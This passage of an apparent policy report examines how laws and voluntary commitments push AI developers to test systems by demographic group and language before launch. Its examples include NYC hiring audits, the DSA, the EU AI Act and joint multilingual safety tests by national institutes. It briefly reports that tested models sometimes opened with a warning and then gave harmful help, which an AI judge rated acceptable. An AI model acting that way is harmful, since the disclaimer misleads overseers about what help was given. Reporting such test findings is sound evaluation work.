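Some of the 95% of employers without a posted audit may not have broken the law, because it applies only if a tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgment, for example when the employer gives its score more weight than any other criterion. Two employers using identical software can therefore have different obligations. Each employer decides whether its own use is covered, and outsiders have no formal way to challenge the decision. A missing audit might mean that the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt, has hidden the report deep in its website, or ran the audit and kept the result private.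 The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell whether an employer is complying.

*City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) reports that some employers stopped using AI hiring tools, which is another reason an audit may be missing. Applicants to those employers may be better off, but nobody has to measure the bias of the people who now read their applications.

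Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports, and these covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This can be consistent with the earlier study, in which 96% of the ratios were above 0.8, because one audit can contain 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. If each had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 61% of audits would include at least one that did.

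Employers can also choose whether to publish, and one with a ratio of 0.5 has a strong reason to decide that its tool is exempt. The published results therefore probably look better than the unpublished ones.

Even the published ratios are uncertain, because in 83% of the audits the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose the earlier example also included 50 applicants of unknown race. If all 50 were Black and the tool rejected them, it would have advanced 36 of 150 Black applicants, or 24%, and the impact ratio would be 0.60 instead of 0.90. If it advanced all 50, the ratio would be 1.43. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the applicants with missing data probably do not all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix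 of races and sexes as the rest, the figure fell to 28%.

An auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. With 5,000 applicants, that could exclude a group of 99 people. Auditors often omitted results for Native Hawaiians, Pacific Islanders and Native Americans.

The law also lets an auditor pool applicants from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. If there is too little real data, the auditor may use test data. At least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, which would make almost any tool look fair. A company could comply quickly this way without learning anything about the people it was about to assess.

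### Weak enforcement

New York City can fine an employer between $500 and $1,500 per violation per day, which comes to as much as $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. But the city relies on complaints, and applicants rarely know enough to file one.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective" in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the department responsible. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

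Together, these figures suggest that employers had little reason to fear a fine. If a complaint had a one-in-four chance of reaching the department, and the department had a one-in-17 chance of recognizing the violation, an employer would be fined after about 1.5% of complaints. The expected fine per complaint would be about $8,000, even at the full annual maximum. This is only a rough illustration, because the department might review a case more carefully after a complaint. The department has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

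Lack of time is a poor explanation for the missing audits. The city passed the law in late 2021 and postponed its start twice, although it published the final rules only three months before they took effect. Repeating an audit should also be easier than running the first one, yet Gerchick and colleagues could find 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of these appeared to reuse data from the same period as the first audit.

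But the trial has limited bearing on new markets, because most of the employers were using tools built by others in a city where they already operated. It mainly shows that a legal duty is a weak incentive when companies can decide whether it applies to them and the authorities rarely check.

### The retreat of federal enforcement

Publishing an audit can expose an employer to legal risk, because US employment law restricts practices that apply the same rule to everyone but disadvantage one group (disparate impact). If an employer posted a ratio of 0.6 under the city's law, that figure might be used as evidence in a federal case against it.

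That federal risk has fallen since April 2025, when President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers could still bring their own lawsuits.

The change could give employers less reason to run disaggregated evaluations if the government is unlikely to pursue disparities, but also less reason to hide any they find. At companies that build AI, politics may matter beyond its effect on legal risk, since an employee at one company linked playing down bias to the political climate.

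This could be a political reason for reduced fairness work, in addition to the commercial one, but the timing limits how much it can explain. In the 186 release reports that Reuel and colleagues studied, nearly all of the decline in bias reporting had happened by the end of 2024, before the order. The order may still have discouraged companies from reversing the decline.

### Error rates in each EU language

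Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online services such as social networks and marketplaces to report the accuracy and possible error rate of any automated systems they use to moderate content. Article 42 requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to break these figures down by each of the EU's 24 official languages. They must also report the number and qualifications of their moderators for each language, as DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) explains.

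The DSA requires a separate figure for Maltese, just as it does for German, even though Maltese has only about half a million speakers and a platform ranking languages by revenue would put it near the bottom. Arabic, Turkish and Russian don't need separate figures, although millions of people in the EU speak them, because the requirement depends on official status. A law of this kind would not have required Facebook to measure its systems in Amharic or Tigrinya.

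The word "accuracy" leaves platforms a lot of room. Most posts break no rules, so a system that does nothing can still be right nearly all the time. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 posts are hate speech in both German and Maltese:

| | German | Maltese |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts removed, out of 100 | 80 | 10 |
| Harmless posts removed by mistake | 20 | 0 |
| Total errors | 40 | 90 |
| Accuracy over 10,000 posts | 99.6% | 99.1% |

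The two accuracy figures differ by half a point, but the Maltese system misses 90% of the hate speech. A useful report would give the share of hateful posts the system caught and the share of its removals that were correct. It would also describe how the platform chose the posts and who decided which ones were hateful. Without those details, a lower error rate in one language might only mean the platform had checked easier posts.

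Platforms' transparency reports have recently become easier to compare because they now use a common format. The first reports in that format were due by late February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026). The largest platforms must publish twice a year. The common format does not guarantee that platforms use the same methods, however. *From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, 2025), which examines Instagram's DSA data, cites earlier research showing that transparency alone does not ensure accountability.

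These figures also describe moderation in languages where the platform already operates, so a platform can launch a feature in all 24 languages and report its first error rates months later. Each figure is also an average, so a single score for French doesn't show how the system treats posts by French speakers of West African descent.

### Assessing risks before a launch

Article 34 of the DSA requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create, including risks to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. They must do this every year and before they introduce any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The assessment has to consider regional and linguistic differences, including those specific to one country.

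In April 2024, TikTok launched TikTok Lite, a version of its app, in Spain and France without first submitting the required risk assessment. The app's rewards programme gave users points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends. Eunews reported that the European Commission, the EU's executive, was concerned that the programme could be addictive, especially for children.

The Commission opened proceedings on 22 April and warned that it intended to suspend the programme. Two days later it noted TikTok's decision to suspend it voluntarily, according to *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU*, a statement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). TikTok's promise to withdraw the programme permanently became binding on 5 August, ending the case after 105 days.

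TikTok clearly entered markets before completing a compulsory check, but its reasons are less clear. It may have been in a hurry, or it may have judged that a rewards programme did not count as critical. The risk at issue was addiction, and even a thorough assessment might not have compared groups of users. But TikTok acted within days once the Commission threatened to stop the programme, whereas employers in New York could ignore a similar requirement for years. The DSA allows fines of up to 6% of a platform's global revenue, but immediately losing a product may have been a more pressing threat.

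A similar question arose over Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its service in the EU, including illegal content and gender-based violence (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission also planned to examine whether X had submitted a risk assessment for Grok before deploying it, according to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*. Opening the case did not establish that X had broken the law.

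People can be at risk in such a case even if they don't use the chatbot. A woman can suffer, for example, if someone uses it to generate a sexual image of her. A test of how well the chatbot answers women and men would miss that harm.

Investigations can also last much longer than the time between model releases. On the same day, the Commission extended another investigation into X that it had opened 25 months earlier, in December 2023. A developer releasing a new model every 69 days, as Anthropic did in autumn 2026, would have released about 11 in that time.

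### What the AI Act asks of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring disaggregated evaluation before launch. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit scoring and policing, as well as AI safety components in some regulated products. A provider that sells such a system in the EU must comply, wherever it is based.

Article 10 requires providers to examine their training and test data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people on whom customers will use the system, and must reflect the relevant geographical and social setting. A company that trained a hiring tool on Brazilian résumés would therefore have to consider whether the data suited applicants in Portugal, even though both groups write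 in Portuguese.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires instructions for customers that include, "when appropriate", the system's performance for specific groups. Annex IV lists the technical documents that a provider must prepare before sale, including signed test reports and the system's accuracy both overall and for specific groups. A provider with only an aggregate score would have an obvious gap in its file. But the Act does not specify which groups to test, how many people to include from each, or how large a disparity is acceptable. Providers give the file to authorities that ask for it, so journalists and researchers may never see the results.

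Many products discussed so far fall outside these rules. A voice assistant or general chatbot is not high-risk under the Act just because millions of people use it, and GPT-5's caste bias would not have made it high-risk either. The list of high-risk uses also makes an exception for detecting financial fraud, so a product in the ten-team study that wrongly blocks people's money transfers might not be covered, though one that screens résumés might be.

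As in New York, companies have some discretion over whether the rules apply to them. A provider may conclude that its system poses no significant risk even though it has a listed use. But in the EU, it must document that conclusion and register the system before launch, and authorities can ask to see the reasoning. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, shortens the registration form but keeps these duties. A regulator could use the register to find companies that exempted themselves, which nobody can do under Local Law 144.

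### Permission to use sensitive data

Privacy law was one of the obstacles practitioners mentioned most, and the Omnibus partly removes that obstacle. The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias. Article 4a extends this permission to companies that use high-risk systems, and to the makers and users of other AI systems and models. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

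Under the rules summarized in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a company must show that synthetic or anonymized data would not be enough. It must also limit reuse of the personal data it uses, keep them secure, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. A speech-recognition company could probably meet the first requirement, since synthetic recordings cannot show how well a system understands real Turkish-German speakers. Deleting the data could be harder for a company that releases a new model every few weeks, because it might have to collect them again to check whether the bias had returned.

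Even where the law permits testing by ethnicity, a company that has never asked its users about their ethnicity still has to find people willing to answer. A team that used privacy law as an excuse not to test can also find another excuse. But if European teams start testing by ethnicity after the law changes, while their deadlines stay the same, privacy rules had probably been holding them back more than launch dates had.

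### A later start and an incentive to launch early

Companies were due to comply with most of the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. EU lawmakers said they delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time. Providers of hiring tools thus gained 16 months in which they could lawfully collect sensitive data and prepare their tests, so lack of time will be a less convincing excuse if they have no results by group in December 2027.

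The law also gives some providers a reason to release early. Under Article 111 of the EU AI Act, the high-risk rules generally do not apply to systems already on the market when the rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. According to the European Union's explanatory text, selling a single unit before that date also exempts later units of the same type and model. A provider that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore avoid the testing rules, while a competitor that launches in January 2028 would have to follow them. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, regardless of when they were launched.

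The exemption should matter less for products that change often, since a major redesign ends it. But to keep the exemption, a provider might postpone improvements, including ones that would help a poorly served group.

The Omnibus also adds two bans that started sooner. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not sell AI systems designed to make sexual images of real people without their consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. Both bans also cover systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. EU lawmakers justified the first ban partly by the harm to women but did not ask companies to measure that harm by group. Preventing such serious abuse is more urgent than finding out whether one group suffers it more often.

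### What each law could reveal about launch pressure

The laws differ in whether companies must test a product before releasing it and in how much they risk by skipping the test.

| Law | Who must act | What they must assess | When | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Employers using hiring tools | Selection or scoring rates by sex and race | Within the year before use | $1,500 per violation per day |
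| DSA, Articles 15 and 42 | Largest online platforms | Accuracy of automated moderation in each official EU language | Twice a year, after launch | 6% of global revenue |
| DSA, Article 34 | Largest online platforms | Risks to users and society, including discrimination | Every year and before critical launches | 6% of global revenue |
| AI Act, high-risk rules | Providers of high-risk systems | Bias in data, and accuracy for specific groups | Before sale, from December 2027 or August 2028 | €15 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is higher |

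(Smaller companies face a lower maximum under the AI Act.)

All of these duties depend on where a product is used. A company that launches a hiring tool only in Nigeria has none of them. The EU and New York are rich markets that companies would probably put in their top tiers anyway, so these laws add protection where companies already have the strongest commercial reasons to test.

The start of the AI Act's high-risk rules could be the best trial so far. If launches cluster in the autumn of 2027, companies probably expect the tests to be costly or slow. If companies launch at the usual rate after the rules start, with results by group in their files, they could evidently have tested earlier. Researchers would need access to those files and to the launch dates companies had planned before they knew about the rules.

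## Proposals and voluntary commitments

Most launches in new markets fall outside the laws of New York and the European Union, so testing by group in those markets depends on what companies choose to do and what outsiders pay for. According to Madaio and colleagues, launch pressure affects data, priorities and resources. Researchers, practitioners and industry bodies have proposed remedies for all three effects, but the evidence for most of them is indirect.

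### Sharing and collecting test data

Holstein and colleagues suggested that companies share test sets. If ten companies wanted to enter the same 40 locales and needed the same 164,000 items, each could pay for 16,400. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025), a review of work from 148 countries, found 2,024 studies that contain a multilingual test, but those tests mostly cover high-resource languages. Building a new one takes many people. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), a multilingual benchmark, credits about 40 people.

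The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models, warns that a public test set loses its value once developers train models on its questions. Translated tests are especially vulnerable, because a model trained on the English original has in effect seen the Hausa version too. The Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief on testing whether models help with weapons and hacking, recommends keeping some test sets private and replacing questions regularly. A shared test set therefore needs someone to control access to it and keep funding new questions.

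The central store of test data that a member of the résumé team proposed would serve the same purpose within one company. One group of employees would recruit speakers in Brazil, obtain their consent and label their recordings, and every product team launching there could use them. This might also simplify the privacy problem, since the legal department would review one collection instead of a request from each team. But the first product to enter a market would still have to wait for the data, and a fraud detector could not use the voice assistant's recordings.

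Local organizations could collect the data instead. They know which dialects and groups exist, while a company's headquarters may not, and local researchers have already produced misinformation data in Swahili that has no equivalent in French. The Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, a joint commitment from September 2026, calls for communities to own and lead such work. E.M. Lewis-Jong, head of the data-sharing company Mozilla Data Collective, described training on text scraped from the internet as the "original sin" of many AI tools, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* (2026).

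The signatories promise both openly licensed data, which any developer may use, and respect for data sovereignty, meaning a community's control over its own data. These promises can conflict, because recordings are not fully open if Yoruba speakers can refuse to let a particular company use them.

### Consultation and release gates

Many practitioners in the ten-team study wanted to consult the people their products affect, but found this hard to fit into a launch schedule. A challenge organized by Singapore's technology regulator suggests that such consultation can be fairly quick. The testing took place in November and December 2024, according to Singapore AISI's *Evaluation Report on "Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages"*. More than 350 people from nine Asian countries tried to make language models produce stereotypes. They succeeded more than 1,000 times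 in regional languages, the Frontier Model Forum reports, and exposed geographic, ethnic and gender biases specific to their communities.

Taking two months to cover nine countries is slow for a company that releases a model every ten weeks, but not for one planning a year of launches. The organizers also needed time to prepare. A count of 1,000 stereotypes does not show how often they occur, so a company could use such an exercise to decide what to test, but not to compare how well its product serves two groups.

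A release gate would go further and make each launch conditional on a test result. For instance, the company might not sell its voice assistant in Brazil if any of six groups gets significantly worse service than the best-served one. This would change the incentives in Holmström and Milgrom's model, because a team could no longer ship without testing. Extra time alone does not change the team's incentives in the toy model.

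With too few items per group, the gate would miss real gaps. It would also block some launches that have none. With five comparisons per locale at 5% significance, about 23% of fair locales would have at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁵, if the comparisons were independent), so about nine of 40 fair launches would fail. Tightening the threshold to 1% would cut that to about two, but the company would then need just over 1,000 items from each group instead of 683 to keep the same chance of detecting a five-point gap.

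Teams would also have a reason to choose easy tests. At least one auditor satisfied New York's law with randomly generated scores, and an internal gate could fail in the same way if the product team chose its own groups and data.

The Frontier Model Forum proposes a less strict approach, with full test coverage for a first tier of languages, basic coverage for a second, and a minimum "safety floor" for low-resource languages. The floor would be a release gate if companies refused to launch below it, but the Forum does not propose that. Its criteria for the first tier include the number of speakers, the variety of scripts and language families, and the availability of resources, but not revenue. The resource criterion favours languages that are already easy to test.

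### Paying for tests and publishing the results

A budget that teams could spend only on evaluation would help practitioners who said they lacked money for testing. It would have to grow with the number of locales. It would probably help most on teams where somebody already wants to run the test, such as the one in Holstein and colleagues' study that gave up on a disaggregated evaluation for lack of staff.

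Funding outside evaluators would make testing less dependent on the company that sets the launch date. Developers have paid some of the organizations that help evaluate their models, but governments and foundations could pay instead. Even a small outside test can be useful, since companies may respond to it quickly, as Microsoft and Face++ did after Gender Shades.

Mandatory disclosure would be cheaper. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to report results by language, by type of harm and, where relevant, by dialect or script, instead of combining them into an aggregate score. It also wants them to report how often human raters disagreed. Onuoha and colleagues want similar detail about each language tested.

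Lawmakers could turn this advice into a rule that every system card list the languages and groups tested, with "not tested" beside the rest. Developers could comply in an afternoon, but a rule that required them to publish bad results without requiring tests could reward developers who run no tests. It would work only if customers or journalists treated "not tested" as a bad result. The rule would also have to cover every release, because companies in New York could decide for themselves that an existing disclosure law did not apply to them.

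### The 2026 language coalition

On 21 September 2026, 60 organizations announced a joint five-year goal of enabling an estimated 3.4 billion people who speak under-represented languages to use AI tools "in their own language and voice". The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, along with African and Indian language-technology groups, UNICEF and the World Bank. OpenAI's signatory is its foundation. The list in the Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) does not include Meta, Apple or any leading Chinese developers.

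Measurement is one of the coalition's four areas of work. The signatories promise "assessments and benchmarks that measure real gains against the global goal", and expect some partners to build scorecards. Their statement also calls for the world to set benchmarks "and ensure model-makers use them". The call to ensure use is the strongest part, because thousands of multilingual benchmarks already exist and developers ignore most of them.

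The statement does not commit any developer to run a particular test, publish its results or hold back a product that does badly. Partners will contribute "in fundamentally different ways", so a company could provide data or money and leave the benchmarks to others. The statement also sets no standard for what counts as being able to use a tool, so the coalition could count a farmer as reached if she can speak to an assistant in Hausa, even if it answers one in three of her questions incorrectly.

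Like any aggregate score, the total of 3.4 billion can hide gaps between groups. A coalition that reached 90% of these people could announce a major success without reaching the other 340 million, who would probably be speakers of the smallest languages. A scorecard by language would show that gap, but not whether older Hausa speakers get worse answers than younger ones. The signatories have not said whether they will measure that difference.

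The signatories have deferred decisions on the coalition's structure, governance and programme of work until the following year. Nobody has yet announced who will choose the first languages, who will run the scorecards, or what happens if a developer refuses to submit its model. The signatories say they will report progress as they reach milestones, but this does not commit them to reporting missed milestones.

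The signatories also say that the barrier "is no longer the technology" and that closing these gaps "requires a decision". If some of the biggest AI developers believe this, it supports the view that priorities have held back work on these languages more than technical difficulty has. But a campaign that is recruiting partners has reason to sound optimistic, and the statement also lists electricity, internet access and affordable devices as obstacles.

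### The commitments made in New Delhi

Several of the same companies had already made a promise about testing in the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced on 19 February 2026 at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. The signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket, according to *India's AI Trajectory* (2026), a summary by the consultancy The Asia Group.

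The companies made two voluntary commitments. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they agreed to publish anonymized statistics on how people use AI, and to strengthen the testing of their systems in under-represented languages and cultures, especially in the Global South. Vaishnaw's speech made the list sound longer. In the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), he introduces "two significant commitments" and then reads out four, the last three of which are about multilingual and contextual evaluation.

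Only the first commitment has a deadline. The companies are due to publish their usage statistics by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, but The Asia Group gives no date for the language tests. It expects companies to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary scheme in which developers describe how they manage risks. A company could therefore report that it had "strengthened" its evaluations without giving a score for any language.

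Opinions on the commitments differ. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls the promise on multilingual evaluation the first of its kind but notes that it is not binding. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan that having any commitments at all was a good sign, and hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, complained that the official outcome left out many of the dangers discussed at the summit.

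There are some signs of follow-up. During the summit, Anthropic announced that it would develop locally relevant evaluations with three Indian organizations, Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI. In a July brief, the Frontier Model Forum cited the commitments as recognition that multilingual testing was inadequate. The brief contains advice but no test results. It covers weapons and hacking, where developers mainly worry about attackers who switch languages, so a company could follow all of it without learning whether its chatbot gives Telugu speakers good medical advice.

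The system cards from September 2026, seven months after the summit, are better evidence of whether the commitment changed anything. Anthropic's contained little about languages. This did not break the commitment, which set no date or minimum, but it shows how little such a commitment requires of a company.

### Joint tests by national institutes

Governments have started to do some of this testing together. Their AI safety institutes began with a trial run on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which showed that they could test in several languages but needed a common method, according to Korea AISI. Singapore led a much larger second exercise with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the UK.

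*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise that used 699 English prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and "jailbreaking" (attempts to talk a model out of its rules). The institutes translated all or part of this set into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu, and native speakers checked the translations. Singapore ran the prompts through two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. An AI judge and people who knew the language then each scored the answers as acceptable or not.

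Human evaluators rated the two models' answers acceptable 85.1% and 73.7% of the time on average. Other languages tended to lag slightly behind English, all within about 10 to 15% of it. Mandarin and Japanese also lagged, so the problem was not limited to low-resource languages. Protection against jailbreaking was the weakest area. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in some other languages, trailing the best one by up to about 14%.

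The most useful finding for companies is that the AI judge disagreed with the human scorers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Often the model had opened with a warning and then given harmful help, and the judge had rated the answer acceptable because of the warning. These disagreement rates are as large as the gaps between languages that the institutes were trying to measure. A company that replaced native speakers with an AI judge to save time could easily miss a real gap or report one that did not exist.

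Translation also caused problems. One Telugu prompt, taken from a Japanese dataset, asked whether a man in Yokohama was another person's biological parent, and the model answered with gibberish that turned into an English passage about the actor Reese Witherspoon. The Canadian team translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. As a result, a prompt about T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* could not test respect for copyright, because the poem has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016.

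For most languages, the institutes used a single run and a few annotators, so small differences between languages may be due to chance. They also withheld which model got which score, so a company choosing between the two for a launch in Kenya could not use the results, even though the models differed by up to 31 percentage points on some categories in Swahili. The institutes did not compare demographic groups.

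The third exercise tested AI agents in English and eight other languages. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) explains that the exercise used two AI judges instead of one and recorded more about the quality of each answer. Institutes can evidently improve a test by repeating it. But the second exercise needed 46 named contributors to cover two models in ten languages, and it took place after both models were public. If each test takes that many people, governments could check a sample of products but not every launch.

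### What delay costs

The main objection to release gates is that they would withhold useful products from people whom companies already serve last. A manager in the ten-team study feared that speakers of third-tier languages could wait two years for a product, and a gate would add to that wait. The same delay would do more harm in poorer countries, where many people who cannot use an AI tutor or health adviser also cannot see a teacher or doctor, as people in rich countries usually can.

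Mark Suzman, chief executive of the Gates Foundation, argues that work on language access must go "full speed ahead" even as some big AI companies urge the industry to slow development of its most advanced models. Even if all AI development froze, he told the Associated Press in the BNN Bloomberg report, he would want to build language datasets for today's tools.

A trial in Sierra Leone shows how much people could lose. Between October and December 2025, Google and the non-profit Fab AI studied 1,763 students in 12 junior secondary schools in a district that, like the rest of the country, has few qualified teachers. They randomly chose half of the 48 mathematics classes to use Gemini's tutoring feature in about half of their lessons. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a gain of 0.26 standard deviations on a mathematics test. That would move a student from the middle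 of the class to the 60th percentile, and equals more than a year of typical progress in poorer countries.

With a year's delay, these students would have missed that gain, and those who left school in the meantime would never have made it up. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. Google helped run and fund the trial of its own product, although an outside firm wrote and scored the tests without knowing which students had used Gemini. Even so, a randomized trial is better evidence of benefit than most products have at launch.

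The average conceals large differences between students. These figures come from the trial's comparisons by group:

| Students | Estimated effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| All | +0.26 |
| One standard deviation above average at the start | +0.45 |
| One standard deviation below average at the start | +0.06 |
| Girls | +0.31 |
| Boys | +0.23 |
| Grade 8 | +0.35 |
| Grade 7 | −0.08 |

The difference between girls and boys could easily be due to chance, but the difference between stronger and weaker students probably is not. Google and Fab AI acknowledge that educational technology often widens such gaps and that more capable AI will not close them by itself. The small loss in Grade 7 is less certain because it rests on only 16 classes and the researchers departed from their planned analysis.

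A strict gate requiring that no group do worse with the tutor would have blocked Google's launch because of the Grade 7 result. Grade 8 students would have missed a gain of 0.35 to spare Grade 7 students a loss of 0.08. A better rule would have let Google launch the tutor for Grade 8 while the researchers investigated the loss in Grade 7.

Whether a release gate is worthwhile depends on what happens to the people the product fails. Suppose a test delays release by three weeks and each week of access is worth one unit to the average user, so the delay loses three units per user. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance of a fault that leaves a tenth of users two units a week worse off than they would be without the product, and that the company would otherwise take a year to notice. If the test catches the fault and the company can protect those users, it prevents an expected loss of 0.3 ×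 0.1 × 2 × 52 ≈ 3.1 units per user, roughly equal to the loss from the delay.

If the fault only makes the product less helpful to that tenth, they are still better off having it, and launching first would be the better choice. An assistant that understands older speakers 75% of the time may annoy them but still be useful. Errors in medical translation, however, can be dangerous. The Gates Foundation warns that a model could translate a pregnant Malawian woman's statement that her waters have broken as "thrown away water", and a midwife who relied on that translation might do nothing. The case for a gate is therefore strongest in health, law and money, and for products that can hurt people who never chose to use them.

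### Releasing in stages

Companies may be able to test a product as they launch it, by releasing it to a limited number of people, measuring how well it works for each group, and expanding only if the results are good enough. The Sierra Leone trial did much of this. It gave 871 students access to the tutor, compared results by prior ability, reading, gender, age and grade, and took only nine weeks of school time. Parents gave consent, and an ethics committee in Sierra Leone reviewed the plan.

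It also took a lot of work, with a monitor at each of the 12 schools and separate organizations to train the teachers, collect the data and write the tests. Because students shared devices, the researchers could not link conversations to individual test results, so they could not tell whether Gemini had explained things worse to the weaker students. They also did not compare students by home language.

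Six weeks into this trial, on 18 November, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro, so the results belong to neither version alone. The researchers accepted this, reasoning that any real class would get the update too. But a company that expands after a successful pilot may be deploying a model that the pilot never tested. It would need to repeat at least a small test, with results broken down by group, after each major update.

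Other projects have used early release to find local faults. The FarmerChat team could choose the best speech-recognition model for each language only because farmers were already using the service and supplying recordings. The image-captioning system's developers learned from customers' complaints that it misidentified celebrities from some countries. But finding a fault does not ensure that it gets fixed. Facebook had no working Amharic classifier when war broke out in Ethiopia, even though its staff had already found the gap.

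A company planning a staged release needs to choose its early users deliberately, because the first people to try a new product are likely to be younger, richer and more urban than those who follow. If a group makes up 2% of users, a random pilot of 1,000 people will include about 20 of its members. For the voice assistant in Brazil, the company could instead recruit about 4,100 people, 683 from each of six groups, and score one request from each person. These volunteers would get the product a few weeks before everyone else. The company would have to ask for their age, region or race at sign-up and decide in advance what result would stop the expansion.

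This would spare companies much of the cost of collecting data, because users would supply it in return for early access. Companies would still have to pay native speakers to transcribe and grade the requests, and a company entering 40 locales at once would need graders in all of them. Launching first in the United States and last in Nigeria is no substitute, because a pilot in one country reveals little about groups in the other.

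A fraud detector is harder to release in stages because the people whose transfers it blocks have not volunteered to test it. The money-transfer company could first run it alongside its existing checks, only recording the transfers it would have blocked. Before the system goes live, investigators could examine a sample of these transfers from each group and count how many were legitimate.
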